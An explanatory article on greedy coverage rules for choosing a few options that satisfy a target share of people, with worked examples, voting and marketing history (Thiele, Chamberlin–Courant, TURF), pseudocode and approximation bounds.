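# Greedy coverage rules: choosing a few options that satisfy a target share of people

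## What a greedy coverage rule does

A greedy coverage rule chooses a small set of options so that a given share of a population finds at least one of them acceptable. It adds options one at a time, each time picking the one acceptable to the most people who do not yet have an option they accept. Computer scientists know the procedure from covering problems, where the task is to cover a collection of things with as few sets as possible. Voting theorists know it as a way to elect a diverse committee.

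Suppose a furniture maker has eight designs for an office chair and can afford to produce only a few of them. No design suits everyone. The maker would be content if 90% of buyers found a chair they could sit in all day, and it wants to use as few production lines as possible. Building the most popular designs may not reach 90%, because they may all appeal to the same buyers.

An *option* is anything that someone could select, such as a chair design, a policy or a written statement. An *approval* is a yes-or-no record of whether a person finds an option acceptable. The *menu* is the set of selected options, and each person uses the one that suits them best. A person who approves at least one option on the menu is *satisfied*, or *covered*. *Coverage* is the share of the population that is satisfied, and the *target share* is the coverage at which selection may stop, which is 90% for the chair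 maker. A buyer who likes five chairs on the menu therefore counts the same as a buyer who likes one.

### The rule in four steps

1. Record which options each person approves, and fix the target share.
2. For every option not yet on the menu, count the still unsatisfied people who approve it. Add the option with the highest count.
3. Take everyone who approves that option out of the count.
4. If coverage has reached the target share, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

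In computer science, a "greedy" procedure takes the best immediate step and never reverses it. Ties need a tie-breaking order, which the chooser should fix beforehand. If the remaining unsatisfied people approve none of the options, no further pick helps, and the rule has to stop short of its target.

The chair maker now has 100 buyers. Fifty approve designs A1, A2, A3 and A4, thirty approve B1 and B2, twelve approve only C, and eight approve only D. The rule breaks ties by picking the lower-numbered design, and it runs as follows.

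| Round | Unsatisfied people who approve each option | Pick | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 to A4: 50 each; B1 and B2: 30 each; C: 12; D: 8 | A1 | 50% |
| 2 | A2 to A4: 0; B1 and B2: 30 each; C: 12; D: 8 | B1 | 80% |
| 3 | A2 to A4: 0; B2: 0; C: 12; D: 8 | C | 92% |

Coverage has passed 90%, so the rule stops with three chairs on the menu and eight people unsatisfied.

Step 3 distinguishes this rule from a popularity count. A2 starts with as many approvals as A1, but once A1 is chosen, adding A2 would satisfy no additional buyers. A maker who built the three most approved designs would build three A chairs and satisfy half the buyers.

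The first three picks add 50, 30 and 12, and a fourth would add 8. These gains can never rise from one round to the next, because an option's count only shrinks as satisfied people are removed from it. Mathematicians call such a measure *submodular*, meaning that an option adds less the more options are already there. Coverage rises in jumps because each option is added whole. Any target above 80% and up to 92% gives the same three chairs, while a target of 93% adds D and satisfies everyone.

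### Two problems, one procedure

The chair maker fixed a target and let the number of chairs follow. It could have done the reverse, and people often run the two tasks together. Write $N(c)$ for the set of people who approve option $c$, and $n$ for the size of the population. The coverage of a menu $W$ is then

$$\mathrm{cov}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\bigcup_{c \in W} N(c)\right|.$$

*Partial set cover* asks for the smallest menu that reaches a target share $t$: minimise $|W|$ subject to $\mathrm{cov}(W) \ge t$. *Maximum coverage* asks how many people a menu of fixed size can reach: maximise $\mathrm{cov}(W)$ subject to $|W| = k$. Chekuri, Quanrud and Zhang (2019), in *On Approximating Partial Set Cover and Generalizations*, define both and apply the same greedy algorithm to both, with only the stopping condition changed. Where options differ in cost, the algorithm divides the number of newly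 covered people by the cost of the option and picks the best ratio. (Anyone who goes to that literature should watch the letter $k$. In partial set cover it usually stands for the number of people to be reached, and in maximum coverage for the number of options.)

In the chair example, the greedy order A1, B1, C, D can be used with either a fixed target share or a fixed number of chairs. With a 90% target, it gives three chairs. With only two production lines, it gives 80% coverage. When tastes are scattered, a fixed target makes the menu longer, while a fixed menu size leaves more people unsatisfied.

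*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020), a textbook on committee elections, gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. A greedy coverage rule with a 90% target picks a and d, which together satisfy 99 voters, and then stops. If the same procedure has to fill three places, it also adds e, which satisfies the one remaining voter.

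The greedy rule does not always find the best menu. Another profile from Lackner and Skowron, which they use to illustrate a different rule, has 23 voters: 3 approve a and b, 6 approve a and d, 4 approve only b, 5 approve only c, and 5 approve c and d. The greedy rule starts with d, which has 11 approvals, then adds b for another 7, and reaches 18 people. The pair a and c reaches 19. With an 80% target, which here means 19 people, the best menu has two options, but the greedy rule needs three because it cannot undo its first choice of d.

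Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method finds the best menu quickly in every case. The greedy rule is fast, and there is a proven limit on how far its menu can fall short of the best one.

### Where the rule came from

The oldest version comes from voting. In 1895 Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, proposed electing the set of candidates that gives voters the greatest total satisfaction, where a voter's satisfaction depends on how many candidates on their ballot win seats. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) recounts that Thiele thought the formula for satisfaction should vary with the purpose of the election. Under what he called the weak method, a voter's satisfaction is 1 as soon as one of their candidates wins, and further winners add nothing, so total satisfaction is the number of voters covered by at least one winner.

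Thiele saw that the best set was hard to compute, so he suggested an approximation called the addition method, which fills the seats one by one. *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (2018) identifies it as the greedy version of his optimisation. The weak method run by addition is therefore a greedy coverage rule with a fixed number of seats. Sweden used the addition method to distribute seats within parties from 1909 to 1921, but it used the standard form, in which a voter's second and third winners still carry some weight.

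Chamberlin and Courant (1983) later arrived at the idea again, apparently without knowing of Thiele's work. In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, they wanted an elected body to represent voters in its deliberations as well as its decisions. They adapted the Borda rule, under which a candidate earns more points the higher a voter ranks them, to select a maximally representative body. Later researchers replaced the rankings with approvals. In that form, the Chamberlin–Courant rule selects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, point out that this is the maximum coverage problem. They apply it to online deliberation, where the "candidates" are participants' statements and the "committee" is a short summary of the discussion.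 *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) describes a use closer to the chair maker's, choosing which products a company should offer. It contrasts this with picking the finalists of a competition, where counting approvals is the natural method.

The idea of stopping once a target is reached comes from computer science. Set cover, the problem of covering every element with the fewest sets, was among the 21 problems that Richard Karp showed to be computationally hard in 1972. The partial version requires covering only some of the elements. *Approximation Algorithm for the Partial Set Multi-Cover Problem* (2018) credits Kearns with a greedy algorithm for it and Slavik with an improvement, stated in terms of the percentage of elements that must be covered. In a greedy coverage rule for people, that percentage is the target share.

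### Lu and Boutilier's budgeted social choice

Social choice theory has mostly looked for one decision for everybody, while recommender systems try to find a different one for each person. At the start of the 2010s, Lu and Boutilier's *Budgeted Social Choice* modeled the cases in between, where decisions can be only partly tailored to individuals. Examples include a factory that can make three variants of a product, a town with money for a few parks, and a search page with room for a limited number of links.

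In the simplest version, the limited choice model, a decision maker may offer $K$ alternatives, and each person's benefit depends on how highly they rank their favourite among those offered. The best slate is the one with the highest total benefit. If a person's benefit is instead 1 when they approve of at least one alternative on offer and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of satisfied people. The model assumes the alternatives are substitutes, so nobody uses more than one. This assumption is reasonable for office chairs but poor for library books, because a reader benefits from having a second.

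Lu and Boutilier also consider budgets other than a limit on the number of alternatives. The decision maker may have a sum of money to spend, or may weigh satisfaction against cost, adding a fourth product only if the gain outweighs the expense of a fourth production line. The second approach needs neither a target share nor a fixed number of alternatives. The problem is harder when each additional user also costs money. If people choose freely, they may all choose the expensive alternative and exceed the budget, so the decision maker has to assign alternatives to people.

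For this general case, Lu and Boutilier devised the algorithm SweetSpotGreedy. For each alternative, it sorts users by how highly they rank it and finds the number of users that gives the highest score per unit of cost. It then picks the alternative with the best ratio, assigns it to those users and repeats. If the budget runs out before every user has an alternative, a second phase undoes the latest picks until a cheaper arrangement fits the budget. When all alternatives cost the same and extra users cost nothing, SweetSpotGreedy gives the same result as the plain greedy procedure.

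One test used 5,738 complete rankings from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election. The members divided roughly into academics and clinicians, with candidates 1 and 3 appealing to one camp, 4 and 5 to the other, and 2 somewhere in the middle. The best pair under Borda scoring was 3 and 4, one from each side, with a score of 18,182. The greedy procedure also chose one from each side, 1 and 5, and scored 17,668, about 97% of the best possible score. The two candidates with the most Borda points overall, 1 and 3, were from the same camp and scored 17,352 as a pair, about 95% of the best. The difference between these two pairs' scores was modest, even though only the greedy pair included a candidate from each camp.

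A second test, on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, gave similar results. The greedy slate matched the best one at every size reported, but the top of the Borda ranking came within 2% of it. Lu and Boutilier attribute the small gap to overlapping tastes, with each type of person tending to like the others' favourites reasonably well. They show that taking the top of the Borda ranking can yield as little as half the best score when one group's favourite is another group's last choice.

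### One procedure, several names

Aziz, Brill and colleagues named the approval version Greedy Approval Voting in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) and described it as a variant of SweetSpotGreedy. They wanted a voting rule that never leaves a large group entirely unrepresented when its members all approve the same candidate, and Greedy Approval Voting meets that requirement.

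Other writers name the rule after the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Lackner and Skowron call it sequential Chamberlin–Courant, or seq-CC, as do Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra in *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025). *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) uses the name GreedyCC. Greedy Cover, a name from set cover, refers to the same way of picking.

The voting versions all fill a committee of fixed size, so a reader who uses a proof or software from that literature has to add the target share. This difference matters most when there are more places than groups. If Greedy Approval Voting has to choose five chairs for the 100 buyers, it picks A1, B1, C and D. No buyers are then left to satisfy, so it fills the fifth place with any design.

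## Deciding who counts as satisfied and where to set the target

The chair maker started with a complete list of approvals and a target of 90%. In practice, the chooser has to come up with both, and a small difference in either can change the menu.

### Menus and packages

A greedy coverage rule suits cases where people can ignore the options they do not use. For example, a buyer who dislikes chair B1 does not have to use it. Lu and Boutilier contrast this kind of choice with placing a highway, where a government cannot build a different route for each resident, and with picking several projects for everyone at once.

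Coverage is a poor measure when all the selected options take effect together. Suppose a council will enact three policies, and a resident values them at +5, −4 and −4, where zero means no change. If their effects add up, the package is worth $5-4-4=-3$ to her, which is worse than no change. It would be worth $\max(5,-4,-4)=5$ if she could live under only the policy she liked best. A coverage count still counts her as satisfied because she approves of one of the three.

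The cases differ in whether adding an option could make someone who never uses it worse off. With office chairs, it could not. Parks are less clear, because most families visit only the one they like best, but someone who lives beside a noisy park has to put up with it even if they never visit.

Rules for an AI system can have the same problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) outlines a design in which people judge a system's answers against a fixed list of principles. The system learns to rate answers on each principle and combine the ratings into one. People might have chosen the principles in an earlier vote, but someone who approved only one of them would still get answers shaped by all of them.

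In intermediate cases, a person benefits from several options but not equally. *Finding a Collective Set of Items* (2014) models these by sorting the chosen items from a person's best to worst and giving each position a weight. With weights 1, 0, 0, only the best item counts, as in coverage. With weights 2, 1, 0, someone who values three chosen items at 5, 4 and 3 gets $2\times5+1\times4=14$. But the model does not allow negative values, so it cannot represent the resident's −4.

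Approvals have a similar gap, since a missing approval may mean that a person is indifferent to an option or that it would seriously harm them. Some voting researchers let people vote against candidates as well as for them, as in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025). A council choosing a package of policies needs to know at least which policies people oppose as well as which they support.

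### Turning a preference into a yes or no

The simplest method is to ask people which options they would accept. Each person then sets their own standard, so a fussy buyer may approve one chair and an easygoing buyer may approve six.

If the data are rankings, the chooser can treat each person's top $j$ options as approved. With $j=1$, each person approves one option, so approvals never overlap. Lu and Boutilier point out that the best menu is then the options with the most first-place votes, so a popularity count does as well as a coverage rule. With a larger $j$, the cut-off can badly misdescribe people, because someone who finds only their favourite acceptable is still credited with $j$ acceptable options. Full rankings are also demanding to provide, and Lu and Boutilier, in *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, list mental effort and loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

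When people rate the options, the chooser needs a threshold rating for counting someone as satisfied. Suppose ten office workers rate three lunch dishes out of 10, and the canteen wants to satisfy 90% of the workers with as few dishes as possible.

| | Dish P | Dish Q | Dish R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 people | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 person | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If a rating of 6 counts as satisfied, nine people accept P, five accept Q and four accept R. The rule picks P, reaches 90% and stops with one dish. If the threshold is 7, nobody accepts P, so the rule picks Q and then R, and reaches 90% with two dishes.

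Both menus have the same coverage, but people's average rating of their best available dish is 5.8 with P alone and 8.0 with Q and R. The lower threshold favours a compromise that nobody loves. A very high threshold also causes problems. At 9, only the five fans of Q can be satisfied, so no menu can cover more than 50% of people.

A ten-point scale does not determine the right threshold for satisfaction. It helps to tie the threshold to something people would do, such as eating in the canteen rather than bringing lunch from home, and to rerun the rule with the threshold one point higher and one point lower.

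### Share-of-choice and TURF

Marketing researchers have long tied satisfaction to behaviour in this way. Belloni, Freund and colleagues (2005), in *Optimizing Product Line Designs*, credit Zufryden (1977) with formulating the problem of designing a product to win the largest market share, now usually called the *share-of-choice* problem.

The data come from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people judge hypothetical products and the researcher estimates how much each feature is worth to each person. Person $i$'s utility for product $p$ is the sum of these "part-worths":

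$$u_i(p)=\sum_k w_{ik}(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the product's version of feature $k$, such as a blue cover or a high back. Kohli and Krishnamurti (1989), in *Optimal product design using conjoint analysis*, compare this with the utility of whatever the person uses now. The new product wins the person over if $u_i(p)>u_i(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the current product. The threshold therefore differs from person to person.

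This makes sense for a firm that wants people to switch, but it is a less convincing measure of satisfaction. Someone with a terrible chair counts as won over by a slightly better one, and someone with an excellent chair may never count.

The same idea extends to several products. *A Branch-and-Price Approach to the Share-of-Choice Product Line Design Problem* measures coverage with a utility threshold, counting the respondents for whom at least one new product exceeds their "reservation utility", the least they would settle for.

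Green and Krieger's 1985 paper, *Models and Heuristics for Product Line Selection*, set out two versions of the problem of choosing a product line. Belloni and colleagues describe these as maximising buyers' utility and maximising the seller's profit, and credit Green and Krieger with first using the greedy method for product lines. Such shortcuts were needed because the number of possible lines grows so fast. Seven features with two versions each give 128 products and 341,376 lines of three.

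Belloni and colleagues note that share-of-choice is submodular but profit is not. A firm that switches from a coverage rule to maximising profit can no longer rely on each added option helping less than the one before.

A hard threshold treats a person just above it as a certain buyer and a person just below it as a certain non-buyer. Akçakuş and Mišić (2021), in *Exact Logit-Based Product Design*, instead use a purchase probability, $e^u/(1+e^u)$, where $u$ is the product's utility relative to buying nothing. Utilities of 0.1 and −0.1 then give probabilities of about 52% and 48%. This is more realistic for a single product, but Belloni and colleagues report a warning from Sawtooth that this kind of model exaggerates the combined share of similar products in a menu. Two identical products can get nearly twice the share of one, although under a coverage rule the duplicate should add nothing.

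TURF, short for *total unduplicated reach and frequency*, is the simpler method. It began in advertising, where buyers of magazine space wanted to avoid paying twice for the same readers. According to the statistician Mullet, people in early surveys ticked the magazines they read regularly, for instance at least three of every four issues. Serra, in *Implementing TURF analysis through binary linear programming*, credits Miaoulis, Free and Parsons with adapting the technique to product lines in 1990. TURF is still heavily used, and *Total Unduplicated Reach and Frequency Optimization at Procter & Gamble* lists it among the company's most frequently used methods for managing a product line.

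In a typical TURF survey, people rate how likely they are to buy each product, often on a five-point scale. The analyst counts either the highest answer ("top box") or the highest two ("top two boxes") as a yes. In a 1993 introduction for a trade magazine, Cohen counts both "definitely" and "probably would buy". In his example of three ice cream flavours, 50% of people choose A, 45% choose B and 25% choose C. A and B together reach 65%, while A and C reach 70%, because fewer of C's fans than B's also choose A.

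Cohen then says that adding B to A and C would raise the total to 85%, which contradicts his own figures. The 15% who like B but not A are the same people who like both B and C, so they already have a flavour and B adds nobody. This mistake is easy to make when working from percentages, which is a good reason to count individual answers instead.

One acceptable option may also not be enough. Serra notes that people like to alternate between foods, so a firm might require each customer to like at least two varieties. The plain greedy rule then has no basis for choosing the first variety, because no single variety satisfies anyone. The firm can instead pick, at each step, the variety liked by the most customers who still have fewer than two they like.

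### Who is in the count

Serra describes a real survey of 150 people and 14 product options. Four options reached 127 people, or 85%. Adding the other ten would have reached no one else, because the remaining 23 people liked none of the 14.

Serra recommends removing such people before the analysis, since no product line can satisfy them. This is reasonable for a firm planning production, but it changes what the target means. Ninety percent of the remaining 127 is 115 people, which is only 77% of everyone surveyed. A target of 90% of the full sample would have been impossible to meet, and the chooser would have learned from this that the list of options was too narrow. Anyone reporting coverage should say whether the denominator includes these people.

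Firms also deliberately narrow the population. Kohli and Krishnamurti suggest counting only people who do not already use one of the firm's brands, so that a new product gets no credit for taking sales from an existing one.

People can carry different weights too. If person $i$ has weight $w_i$, the rule adds up the weights of the unsatisfied people who approve each option, and coverage becomes

$$\mathrm{cov}_w(W)=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{satisfied by}\ W} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

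Serra weights people by how often they buy. Suppose each of the eight buyers who approve only chair D orders five chairs a year, while everyone else orders one. The total weight is then 132 instead of 100. The rule now picks A1 (50), D (40) and B1 (30), then stops at 120 out of 132, or 91%. This leaves out the twelve buyers who wanted C instead of the eight who wanted D, so coverage by headcount falls from 92% to 88%.

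Weighting people by their purchases suits a manufacturer, but it would be strange for a library or a clinic, where heavy users have no obvious claim to decide what everyone else can get. Cohen suggests analyzing heavy and light users separately, which at least shows whether one set of options serves both groups.

Sometimes the right unit is a person in a particular situation. A runner may want one shoe for roads and another for mud, which a single yes or no for each shoe can't record. The chooser can treat "this runner on roads" and "this runner in mud" as two entries, each with its own approvals. The weights of each person's entries should add up to one so that people with more entries don't count more.

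Even then, someone has to decide what it takes to satisfy the whole person. If the menu suits a runner in three of four situations, averaging gives 0.75 of a satisfied person. A rule like the one for magazine readers, where three out of four is enough, gives 1. Requiring every situation gives 0. Averaging is fine when a bad fit is only a nuisance, but if the runner could break an ankle in the fourth situation, good fits in the other three should not make up for it.

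### Which options are allowed

Approval shows that an option is acceptable to the person who approves it, not that it is safe or respects the rights of people who never use it. Fifty buyers who have seen only a picture of a chair might approve it even though it tips over. The chooser has to set limits for safety and rights separately and apply them before counting approvals.

Coverage can depend on whether the maker tests the chairs for safety before or after applying the rule. Suppose the rule chooses A1, B1 and C, and A1 then fails a safety test. Removing A1 cuts coverage from 92% to 42%. If the maker had tested the chairs first, the rule would have started with A2, which the same fifty people approve, and still reached 92%.

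Product designers already do something like this for practical limits. Akçakuş and Mišić define the set of feasible designs at the start and search only within it. Kohli and Krishnamurti's methods build a design one feature at a time, so they cannot check finished designs in advance. Instead, they keep enough spare candidates to guarantee that at least one finished design is feasible.

A safety limit should exclude unsafe options rather than lower their scores, because enough approvals can outweigh a penalty. People who approve only excluded options should stay in the population and count as unsatisfied. If the chooser drops them, a stricter safety rule can appear to raise coverage.

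Some options may be compulsory, such as a product that sells so well that a firm refuses to discontinue it. The greedy rule then starts with that product on the menu and its approvers already removed from the people left to satisfy.

### Reading a coverage curve

A coverage curve plots the share of people satisfied after each pick. For the chair maker, it runs 50%, 80%, 92%, 100%, so the four picks add 50, 30, 12 and 8 people. With a fixed target, selection stops at the first pick where the curve reaches or passes the target. Another approach is to set the smallest gain that justifies adding an option.

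| Smallest gain worth another chair | Chairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 people | 4 | 100% |
| 9 to 12 people | 3 | 92% |
| 13 to 30 people | 2 | 80% |
| 31 to 50 people | 1 | 50% |

The minimum can come from costs. If a production line costs $c$ and each newly satisfied buyer is worth $v$, another chair pays for itself when it adds at least $c/v$ buyers. If a line costs $20,000 and a buyer is worth $2,000, the minimum is ten buyers, and the maker stops at three chairs.

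Because gains never rise, the maker can stop at the first one that is too small without worrying that a better chair is waiting further down the list. The next gain also limits what a longer menu could achieve. After A1 and B1, the best remaining chair adds 12 people, so no two extra chairs could add more than 24. (C and D actually add 20.)

A fixed target and a minimum gain can lead to very different menus when tastes are scattered. Suppose the first two chairs picked satisfy 80 of 100 buyers, and each of the other twenty accepts only one chair, a different one for each buyer. Every further chair then adds one buyer, so a 90% target requires ten more production lines. If each new chair must instead add at least ten buyers, the rule stops at two chairs and leaves all twenty unsatisfied.

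Cohen gives a longer curve, for a maker of air fresheners that surveyed 500 people about twelve fragrances. The firm wanted to keep its four strongest sellers, which together reached 73%. Adding a new fragrance, V, raised this to 81%, and adding another, X, raised it to 88%. Adding an older one, E, would have brought it to 90%, and then adding the new fragrance W would have brought it to 91%. W would have added only one point, even though 35% of people said they would buy it, because nearly all of them already had something they liked. X added seven points even though it appealed to only 17%.

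Cohen recommended stopping at six fragrances, which satisfied 88% of the people surveyed, because the remaining gains would not cover their cost. A strict 90% target would have kept fragrance E as a seventh. The two points it added came from about ten of the 500 people surveyed, which is a weak basis for adding a product even before allowing for sampling error.

A chooser who looks at the curve first can also pick a target that excludes an inconvenient group. If the chair maker would rather not build C, it can look at the results and then claim that 80% was always the goal. Writing down the target or the minimum gain before running the rule makes this harder.

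## Running the rule and judging the result

A computer can run the rule on an ordinary survey in well under a second. Judging the menu takes longer because the output doesn't show whether a shorter one would have reached the target. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much longer than necessary the menu can be, and a few checks on the actual data can often give a much tighter limit.

### The procedure in full

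In pseudocode, with $t$ for the target share and $T$ for the number of people it amounts to, the rule looks like this.

```
T ← t × number of people, rounded up
menu ← empty
satisfied ← 0
for each option c:
    count[c] ← number of people who approve c

while satisfied < T:
    c ← option with the highest count
        (if tied, the earliest in the tie-breaking order)
    if count[c] = 0:
        stop and report that the target is out of reach
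    add c to menu
    for each unsatisfied person i who approves c:
        mark i as satisfied
        satisfied ← satisfied + 1
        for each option d that i approves:
            count[d] ← count[d] − 1

return menu
```

The program removes each person from the counts only once, by subtracting one from the count of every option they approve, so the number of subtractions can't exceed the number of approvals. If 10,000 people each approve 20 of 200 options, the program makes at most 200,000 subtractions and scans 200 counts for every pick.

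Sometimes a count takes a lot of computation, for instance when a firm has to run a simulation to estimate who would accept a product. Counts can only fall, so an old count is an upper limit on the current one. The program can recompute the count for just the option with the highest old count, and pick that option immediately if its new count is at least as high as every other option's old count.

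Tie-breaking can change the length of the menu. Suppose there are four people and three options, where A suits people 1 and 2, B suits 2 and 3, and C suits 3 and 4. All three options start with two approvals. If the tie goes to A, the rule picks A and C and satisfies everyone, but if it goes to B, the rule has to pick all three. A chooser can run the rule with several random orders and keep the shortest menu, provided they decide to do this before seeing which options win.

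The same loop can stop at a fixed menu size or a minimum gain instead of a target. When several stopping conditions apply, recording which one ended the run helps show whether more options would increase coverage. A run that stopped at 84% because the menu was full may have left out several good options, but none remain if it stopped because no other option added anyone.

### Options with different costs

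When picking the option that adds the most people per unit of cost, each option's count should be capped at the number of people still needed to reach the target. A chair maker ten buyers short of its target might have a choice between a chair that adds 100 buyers for $50,000 and one that adds exactly ten for $6,000. The expensive chair adds 2 buyers per $1,000 and the cheaper one about 1.7, so without the cap the maker would spend $50,000 to gain the ten buyers it needs. With the cap, the expensive chair counts as adding only ten buyers, or 0.2 per $1,000, and the maker builds the cheaper one.

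A fixed budget causes a different problem. With $100,000 to spend, the maker might have to choose between a chair that satisfies two buyers for $1,000 and one that satisfies 100 buyers for $100,000. The rule picks the cheaper chair because it satisfies more buyers per dollar, but the remaining $99,000 won't cover the other, so only two buyers are satisfied instead of 100.

Chekuri and colleagues show that if the last option may overshoot the budget, the ratio rule covers at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%, with $e \approx 2.718$) of the most people any menu within the budget could cover. A chooser who can't overshoot should take either the greedy menu or the best single option that fits the budget, whichever covers more people. The greedy menu and the overshooting option together cover at least 63% of the best possible number, so one of them must cover at least half of that, or about 32%. More elaborate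 versions, which try every small starting menu, restore the 63% guarantee.

### When the greedy menu is too long

Even with equal costs, the rule can fail to find the smallest menu, as it did with the 23 voters earlier. In another example, fourteen people sit in two rows of seven. Option R1 satisfies everyone in the first row, and R2 everyone in the second. Options X1, X2 and X3 satisfy eight, four and two people respectively, each split evenly between the rows, and no one approves more than one X option.

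| Round | R1 | R2 | X1 | X2 | X3 | Pick | People satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | X1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | X2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | X3 | 14 |

R1 and R2 would have satisfied everyone with two options. The rule picks three because, in every round, an X option adds one more person than either row would. If the target had been 12 people, the rule would have stopped after X1 and X2. That is the fewest options possible, since no single option satisfies 12 people.

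The pattern gets worse with more people. With two rows of 1,023 and X options that satisfy 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 2, the greedy rule needs ten options to satisfy all 2,046 people, though the two rows alone would do it. At a target of 90%, the rule needs four. Most of the extra options go to satisfying the last few people, so the rule often needs far fewer options when the target is below 100%.

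### How far behind it can fall

The rule cannot do arbitrarily badly, because coverage is submodular. In symbols, a measure $f$ is submodular if, whenever menu $A$ is part of a larger menu $B$ and option $c$ is in neither,

$$f(A\cup\{c\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{c\})-f(B).$$

The proofs rely mainly on one consequence of this. If a group of $k$ options together would add $g$ people to the current menu, some option in the group would add at least $g/k$ people by itself.

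Now let $k^*$ be the size of the smallest menu that reaches the target $T$, and let $g_i$ be the number of people by which the greedy menu falls short of $T$ after $i$ picks. The $k^*$ options of the best menu could close the whole gap, so at least one of them would close $1/k^*$ of it. The greedy rule picks an option that adds at least as many people. Therefore

$$g_{i+1}\le\left(1-\frac{1}{k^*}\right)g_i,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad g_i\le T\left(1-\frac{1}{k^*}\right)^i\le T\,e^{-i/k^*}.$$

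*Set Cover (unweighted version)* uses this argument for a target of everyone, and it works for any target. To bring the gap down to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target, about $k^*\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ picks are enough. If five options could reach the target and the chooser will accept a 5% shortfall, that comes to $5\times\ln 20$, or 15 options. (The slightly sharper formula with $1-1/k^*$ gives 14.)

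The shortfall is a share of the target, so with a target of 900 people, a 5% shortfall is 45 people. If the best possible choice uses five options, each pick closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap, rounded up to a whole person. After 14 picks the gap is at most 38 people, but closing it completely can take another 13. The rule is therefore guaranteed to need at most 27 options, compared with the best possible five. This is a weak guarantee, although the rule is very unlikely to need close to 27 options on real survey data.

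The argument fails if the measure is not submodular, as with the customers who each want at least two varieties of food. Counting the varieties each customer gets, up to two, makes the measure submodular again. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* includes this among the problems the greedy rule handles well, provided everyone has to get their full number.

The greedy rule works less well when each customer needs two varieties but only a share of customers has to be satisfied. If the firm needs to satisfy five customers, it could sell P and Q, which the same five people like. But the rule would first pick a variety that ten other people like, because its count is higher, even if each of those ten would need a different second variety. *Approximation Algorithm for the Partial Set Multi-Cover Problem* notes that combining partial targets with multiple requirements makes the problem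 far harder to approximate than either does separately.

### The harmonic bound

A more careful proof also handles different costs. It spreads the cost of each greedy pick equally over the people that pick newly satisfies. Consider one option from the best menu, with cost $c$ and eight approvers. When the first of the eight becomes satisfied, the rule could have picked this option and paid $c/8$ per person, so it has paid no more than that. When seven remain, it pays at most $c/7$ for the next one, and so on up to $c$ for the last. The eight people therefore cost at most $c$ times

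$$H(8)=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac18\approx 2.72.$$

$H(d)$ is the $d$-th *harmonic number*, which is close to $\ln d+0.58$ when $d$ is large. Summing over the best menu shows that greedy full coverage costs at most $H(\Delta)$ times the minimum, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of people any option satisfies.

For a partial target the proof takes more care, because the greedy menu and the best menu may satisfy different people. Kearns proved in 1990 that the greedy cost is at most $2H(n)+3$ times the minimum for a population of $n$. Slavik later lowered this to

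$$H(\min\{T,\Delta\}).$$

With 1,000 people, a target of 900 and no option that satisfies more than 200, Kearns's limit is about 18 times the minimum cost and Slavik's is about 5.9 times.

An older theorem by Wolsey, from 1982, gives practically the same answer. It applies to any submodular measure that takes whole-number values. Chekuri and colleagues explain that coverage capped at the target, $\min\{T,\text{people satisfied}\}$, is such a measure. They state Wolsey's limit as $1+\ln d$, where $d$ is the most that any single option adds to the capped count. In the example, the limit is about 6.3.

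Wolsey's theorem also allows separate targets for different groups. The chooser caps each group's count at its own target and adds the capped counts. Suppose the eight buyers who accept only chair D work in hospitals, and the chair maker has promised to satisfy six of them as well as 90% of all buyers. After choosing A1 and B1, the chair maker needs ten more buyers overall. Chair C counts for ten, while D counts for eight towards the overall target and six towards the hospital target, for a total of 14. The rule now picks D before C and ends with all four chairs.

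When costs differ, the harmonic bound can't be tightened, because *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) gives a family of cases that come arbitrarily close to it. In a version with ten buyers, one shared chair suits everybody and costs $101,000. Ten custom chairs suit one buyer each and cost $100,000 divided by 10, by 9, by 8 and so on, so their prices range from $10,000 to $100,000. In each round, the cheapest remaining custom chair costs slightly less per remaining buyer than the shared one. The rule therefore selects all ten custom chairs, for about $293,000, when the shared chair alone would have been enough. With a target of nine buyers, it leaves out the most expensive custom chair and the total is about $193,000, still nearly twice the price of the shared chair.

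Probably no other fast method can do much better than the greedy rule in the worst case. Dinur and Steurer showed that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee full coverage with a menu noticeably smaller than $\ln n$ times the minimum size. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

The problem can still be hard when the target is below 100%. If 100 people who approve nothing are added to a hard case with 900 people, a 90% target for the resulting 1,000 requires satisfying all 900 of the original people, which is exactly as hard as before.

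### A fixed number of options

The same argument gives a guarantee for maximum coverage. Let the "target" be the number of people that the best menu of $k$ options can satisfy. After $k$ greedy picks, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of that number, so the greedy menu satisfies at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k$$

of the best possible total. This is 75% for two options, and it falls towards $1-1/e$, or 63%, as the menu grows. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Limitations of Greed*, note that no proof could raise this figure for the greedy rule by any margin, however small, because some cases come as close to it as one likes. The large version of the two-row example is nearly such a case. With two options, the rule satisfies 1,536 of 2,046 people, or 75.1%. They also cite Feige's result that a fast method with a better guarantee by any constant amount is impossible, again unless P = NP.

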